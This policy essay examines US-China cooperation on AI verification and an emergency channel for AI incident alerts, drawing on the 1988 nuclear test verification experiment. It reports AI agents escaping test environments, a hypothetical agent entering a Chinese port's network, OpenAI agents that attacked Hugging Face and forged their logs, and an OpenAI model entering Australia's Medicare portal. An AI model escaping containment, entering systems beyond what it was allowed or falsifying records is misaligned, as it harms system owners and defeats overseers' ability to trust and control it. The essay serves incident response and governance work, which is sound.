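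The project was also more official than it looked. The Soviet Academy was a state institution, and no American could have installed a seismometer in Kazakhstan without the government's approval. Track two experts on AI would face the same limits. They could show that a method works, perhaps by testing an open-weight model together or trying out an inspection at a university data centre, but they could not demand entry to a company's site a year later if relations had worsened. So they can help develop verification, but a government should not rely on them to carry it out.

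### Nevada and Semipalatinsk, 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment was official from the start. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on seismic signals recorded by distant American stations.

Those signals were easy to misread. Seismologists later worked out formulas linking yield to magnitude at the two sites, and by these a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan produced a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would have calculated about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts made some allowance for the difference in geology but disagreed about how much. Both sides could therefore accept the seismic recordings and still disagree about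 whether anyone had cheated.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests at close range. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Scientists could then compare the result with the seismic signals from the same test.

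The experiment gave the governments experience of using a method at both sites, and data for interpreting distant signals. It did not establish whether either country was complying, since each host chose the explosion and knew that visitors would be measuring it. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, which included a right to measure larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force that December. Political relations had improved greatly by then, so the experiment was not the only reason for this progress.

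An AI version could start with one American and one Chinese open-weight model, so neither side would have to reveal a secret model. CAISI and an institute named by Beijing would each run the same tests on both models while the other's staff watched. If their scores differed, they could check whether the cause was the settings, the time each model had or the marking. CAISI already did a small part of this alone when it reproduced DeepSeek's science score. A harder second round could use an unreleased model, with the host's testers running it and the visitors choosing the questions.

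## A worked case: warning the other government of an AI incident

A government that wants to warn another about a runaway AI agent may have only hours to do so. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. Technical staff would have to supply most of the information in a warning, but only an official could send it on a government's behalf. Neither government has said publicly who would do these jobs, how serious an incident would have to be to warrant a warning, or what the country receiving it should do.

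### What the two governments have agreed

The day after Bessent proposed an alert system for national security incidents, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Both governments had announced the channel by 26 September, which may have left little time to settle the details.

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. China's one-sentence description doesn't either. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said in November that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. This suggests that the warning would come from the country whose model caused the incident, not the country harmed by it.

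Washington is unlikely to let an international body receive or judge the alerts. Stan quotes Kratsios as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What should count as an incident

The most precise public definition of an AI incident is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the think tank IAPS. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. The event must also endanger life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. One of their examples is a hijacked AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not count, because it can be repaired without an emergency call.

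Elmgren and Koh would also keep reports of hostile acts by a state out of the channel, since each government might otherwise use it to accuse the other. But in the first hours of an intrusion, nobody may know whether a state is behind it. Their proposal partly deals with this by limiting messages to technical facts and leaving blame to other channels.

Christopher LaRoche criticised the September plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As EconoTimes summarises his argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even though the channel exists.

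Kyle Chan of Brookings would start anyway, with "selective sharing". The governments would exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, some of it already public, and work out detailed rules as they went along, China Daily reports. This is a sensible way to begin routine exchanges, but it is riskier in an emergency, when two officials who have never agreed on what an alert means would have to work that out quickly.

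Testers could list observable signs, such as an agent leaving its test environment or reaching a foreign network, and political leaders could choose which ones justify an alert. If they set the threshold too low, the officer on duty may miss a serious notice among many minor ones. Kimmel suggests inviting public comments from companies and scientists before the talks, as Washington did for its new Board of Trade with China. Kimmel would ask, among other things, about early signs of danger from the latest open-weight models.

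Some proposals include much more than a threshold for alerts. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot achieve this much. An alert threshold should be easier to agree on than a red line, because a country that crosses the threshold has to notify the other government but has not broken a promise.

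### Who would run the channel

The idea of an AI hotline is older than the September agreement. An article in Lawfare described a scenario in which an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and the US military wants Beijing to know that the drone's behaviour is unintended. The governments could set up a new line or build on existing crisis channels. Before joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lucy Luo studied whether a US-China AI hotline was feasible while at Pivotal Research, according to Carnegie's *Lucy Luo*.

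More recent proposals differ on who should be in charge. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing body with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

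A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and the governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. It is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

Elmgren and Koh propose something closer to a duty desk in civilian agencies, because they think military institutions are especially likely to cut contact when relations worsen. Xiao would start with even less. The relevant agencies would name emergency contact points, which could later develop into a formal crisis mechanism.

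| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Where military incidents would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Godek and Elmgren | Representatives appointed by each government, above subgroups that include technical officials and industry | Cyber incidents to the new body; incidents in the physical world to existing defence channels |
| Elmgren and Koh | State Department with CAISI; Foreign Ministry with the internet regulator, or the regulator alone | Outside the channel if they are clearly hostile acts by a state |
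| Xiao | Contact points in the relevant agencies | Not specified |

These proposals are compatible, and Elmgren worked on two of them. A committee can write definitions and review events, but answering an urgent message at night requires contact points who know what they are allowed to say. The governments could name the contacts first and let the committee improve the rules afterwards.

Treasury leads the dialogue for Washington but would be an odd place for the duty desk. Elmgren and Koh prefer the State Department because it already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other governments. A State Department official directs that centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. The AI desk's deputy could come from CAISI, so that a diplomat and a tester would work in the same office.

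On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh value the internet regulator's technical staff and its closeness to senior leaders. They hope it could pass an alert to experts without first sending it up the political chain. But the regulator may not be able to test a frontier model itself, so the desk might also need an institute such as the Shanghai AI Lab on call.

### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company in California is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a port operator in Ningbo, on China's east coast. An alert about the incident would pass through five stages.

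| Stage | Who knows enough | Who may decide | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company notices | Its engineers, who have the agent's instructions and logs | The company, on whether to tell the government | Nobody is watching; the logs are false; lawyers advise silence |
| A government tester confirms | CAISI, with the company's help | CAISI, on what it will vouch for | The company withholds records; the tests take too long |
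| An official decides to notify | The tester knows the event, and diplomats know how Beijing may react | The official with authority over the channel | Agencies disagree; nobody is on duty |
| The other side interprets | The port's engineers and China's technical staff | Chinese officials, on how to respond | They take the alert for a confession or a trick, or nobody reads it |
| Experts review | Engineers and testers from both countries | Both governments, on what evidence to share | The review turns into an argument about blame |

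The company's engineers can see what they told the agent to do and which addresses it contacted. They may not know that one of those addresses belongs to a port, or whether the agent has touched anything that controls cranes. The company also has reasons to wait, since an early report could bring lawsuits or alarm customers. Elmgren and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped, so the official channel could fail before any official hears of the event.

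CAISI could run the same agent in a sealed copy of the test environment and see whether it escapes again. A second escape would be good evidence of an accident, but the test might take days. The tester should therefore separate the question of whether an American agent is inside a Chinese network from the question of why it went there. The company may be able to answer the first from its records within an hour, and that is enough for a first notice marked "unconfirmed". The explanation can follow in a second message.

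An official should decide whether to notify because the message will commit the US government to a version of events and could reveal a weakness in the port's software that an American intelligence agency would rather keep secret. If every agency has to approve the text, the notice will arrive after the port has found the agent by itself. Leaders could avoid this by approving a standard form in advance and letting the duty official send it without further permission. They would still have to approve anything beyond the form, such as an apology or an offer of compensation.

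In Beijing, officials would have to decide whether to believe the notice. A government that had attacked the port on purpose might also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 30 per cent suspicion of an attack. They think an honest government would send a bare assurance 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker 80 per cent of the time. After receiving one, their suspicion should be

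(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28,

which is hardly lower than before. Now suppose the notice includes the agent's network addresses and instructions for shutting it out. If an honest government would send these 90 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent, the suspicion should fall to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

The numbers are invented, but the case shows why engineers should help diplomats write the alert. Engineers know which details would let the port stop the agent and which would mostly help a thief copy it.

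A voluntary channel cannot force Beijing to do much with the notice. A useful minimum would be for Beijing to acknowledge it, name a technical contact and say whether the port is safe. The governments could also agree that sending a notice does not count as admitting responsibility, because otherwise lawyers on both sides would advise against using the channel.

The review a few weeks later needs the company's engineers, the port's engineers and testers from both countries. They could establish how the agent got out and whether the first notice was accurate, then recommend changes to the form or the threshold. Officials would decide which logs to hand over. Godek and Elmgren are right to treat review as a separate step, because people trying to stop an intrusion have little time to agree on its cause.

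An alert about an open-weight model would often start outside the developer's country. If a criminal gang downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the Chinese developer has no logs of the gang's activity and may not know about it. The victim is likely to notice first. A channel that carries only warnings from the developer's country would miss this case, so the victim's government should also be able to use the channel to ask questions.

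### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a hard test of the early stages. The OpenAI agents forged logs, so OpenAI could not safely have copied its own records into an alert. A CAISI tester would have wanted to compare them with Hugging Face's records, or with network provider records that the agents could not alter.

It is less obvious that Washington should have told Beijing. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so an official could reasonably have called the attack a domestic crime. But developers in many countries, including China, share models and data through Hugging Face. If the agents might have changed those files, Chinese users needed to know which ones to check. An early notice could have listed them without revealing how OpenAI's agents worked.

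The public learned the details at least four weeks after the attack. Chen does not say when OpenAI told the US government, so it is hard to say whether an official channel would have been faster. Xiao treats the reported use of a Z.ai model to contain the agents as a sign that international cooperation matters. Using the model may have involved very little cooperation, since anyone can download an open-source model without asking its developer.

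In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the incident only in September.

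A US-China channel would not have covered this incident, because Australia is not a party to it. No channel between governments would have helped if OpenAI had not yet told its own government. The delay seems to have arisen before OpenAI did so, whether it noticed the intrusion in June and kept quiet or found out later. The remedy is a domestic rule requiring companies to report such intrusions within a fixed time, which the United States and China can each adopt without negotiating with the other.

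If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Washington would probably not have had to send an alert under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because the intrusion did not endanger life or property on a large scale. But Chinese officials who discovered in September that an American model had been inside a government database in June would probably have suspected spying. That misunderstanding could have done much more harm than the intrusion itself.

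The definition therefore needs a second trigger. A government should send an alert when it learns that an AI system from its country has accidentally entered the other government's systems, however little damage it did. Investigators can usually establish that an intrusion happened more easily than they can estimate its consequences. Intelligence agencies might object that regular notices of accidents would make every intrusion without a notice look deliberate. That is a real drawback for them, but it is also part of why the notices are informative.

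| Event | Danger to life or property needing a large response | Accidental entry into the other government's systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Arguable | No |
| Medicare portal, if it had been Chinese | Probably not | Yes |
| The hypothetical Ningbo port | Yes, if the agent could reach the cranes | Only if the state runs the port's systems |

Many Chinese ports belong to state companies, so the governments would also have to decide whether "government systems" covers those ports. That is a political choice, though a lawyer can draft the rule and an engineer can say which networks are connected.

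### Calls that nobody answers

In February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

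The balloon was one of several such cases. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which would be far too slow in the Ningbo port case.

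Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, ask why Beijing ignores such calls. Their title refers to a driver who goes faster because a seatbelt makes speeding feel safe. If Beijing thinks a dependable crisis line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China, it has a reason not to answer.

This objection is weaker for an AI alert than for a call like Austin's. Austin wanted a conversation at a moment when China's leaders may have preferred to show anger. The notice about the port is a written message with information Chinese engineers can use, and it can help even if nobody replies. A government also has less reason to fear that such notices will encourage recklessness, since a company gains little from letting its agent stray into a foreign port's systems.

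The objection is stronger when the alert would have to come from Beijing. China described the balloon as a civilian airship that had blown off course. If that was true, the most useful message would have been a Chinese warning before the Americans found it. A Chinese official whose country's AI agent had entered an American power company's network would also have to decide whether to warn Washington, and might reasonably fear being punished at home for admitting the intrusion. Elmgren and Koh see a hopeful sign in China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that officials are preparing for such events, though not that they would report them to Washington.

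The maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model has had similar trouble. After China suspended military talks in 2022, the agreement's working group met in Honolulu for the first time since December 2021, VOV World reports. Officers later met again in Qingdao, China, according to the South China Morning Post. The arrangement has survived for more than 25 years, but it was unavailable for much of the period when relations were worst, and an emergency channel has to work at such times.

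Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies to keep the channel working. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for building that habit early. A short weekly test message would show whether the line works and whether anyone answers. If Beijing made a political decision to stop answering, Washington would find out before a crisis and could look for another route, though the tests would not prevent either government from making that decision.

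### Exercises in track two

Track two participants could rehearse the Ningbo case over a weekend. Former officials from each country would play the duty officers, and engineers would supply technical details that change during the exercise. The organisers could send the Chinese team two versions of the notice, one with instructions for blocking the agent and one without, and compare how the players interpret them. The results would be a better guide than the invented percentages above, although a few teams of volunteers would be a small sample.

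Such an exercise might reveal that the translated form is ambiguous or that an acknowledgement takes six hours because nobody knows who is authorised to send it. The participants could then publish an improved form, with a short list of facts that every notice should include. Elmgren and Koh point to existing templates that participants could build on, including a common reporting framework for AI incidents from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

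Retired officials may answer a simulated call that serving officials would be told to ignore. The players also cannot know what an intelligence agency would refuse to disclose, or make a company report an accident it would rather hide. Kimmel wants governments to move closer to the margins of track two dialogues on AI. Here, they could send the people who will staff the desks to a second round of the simulation, which would make it a track 1.5 exercise. Those people would learn how their counterparts read an alert, and could tell their ministries which permissions they lacked.
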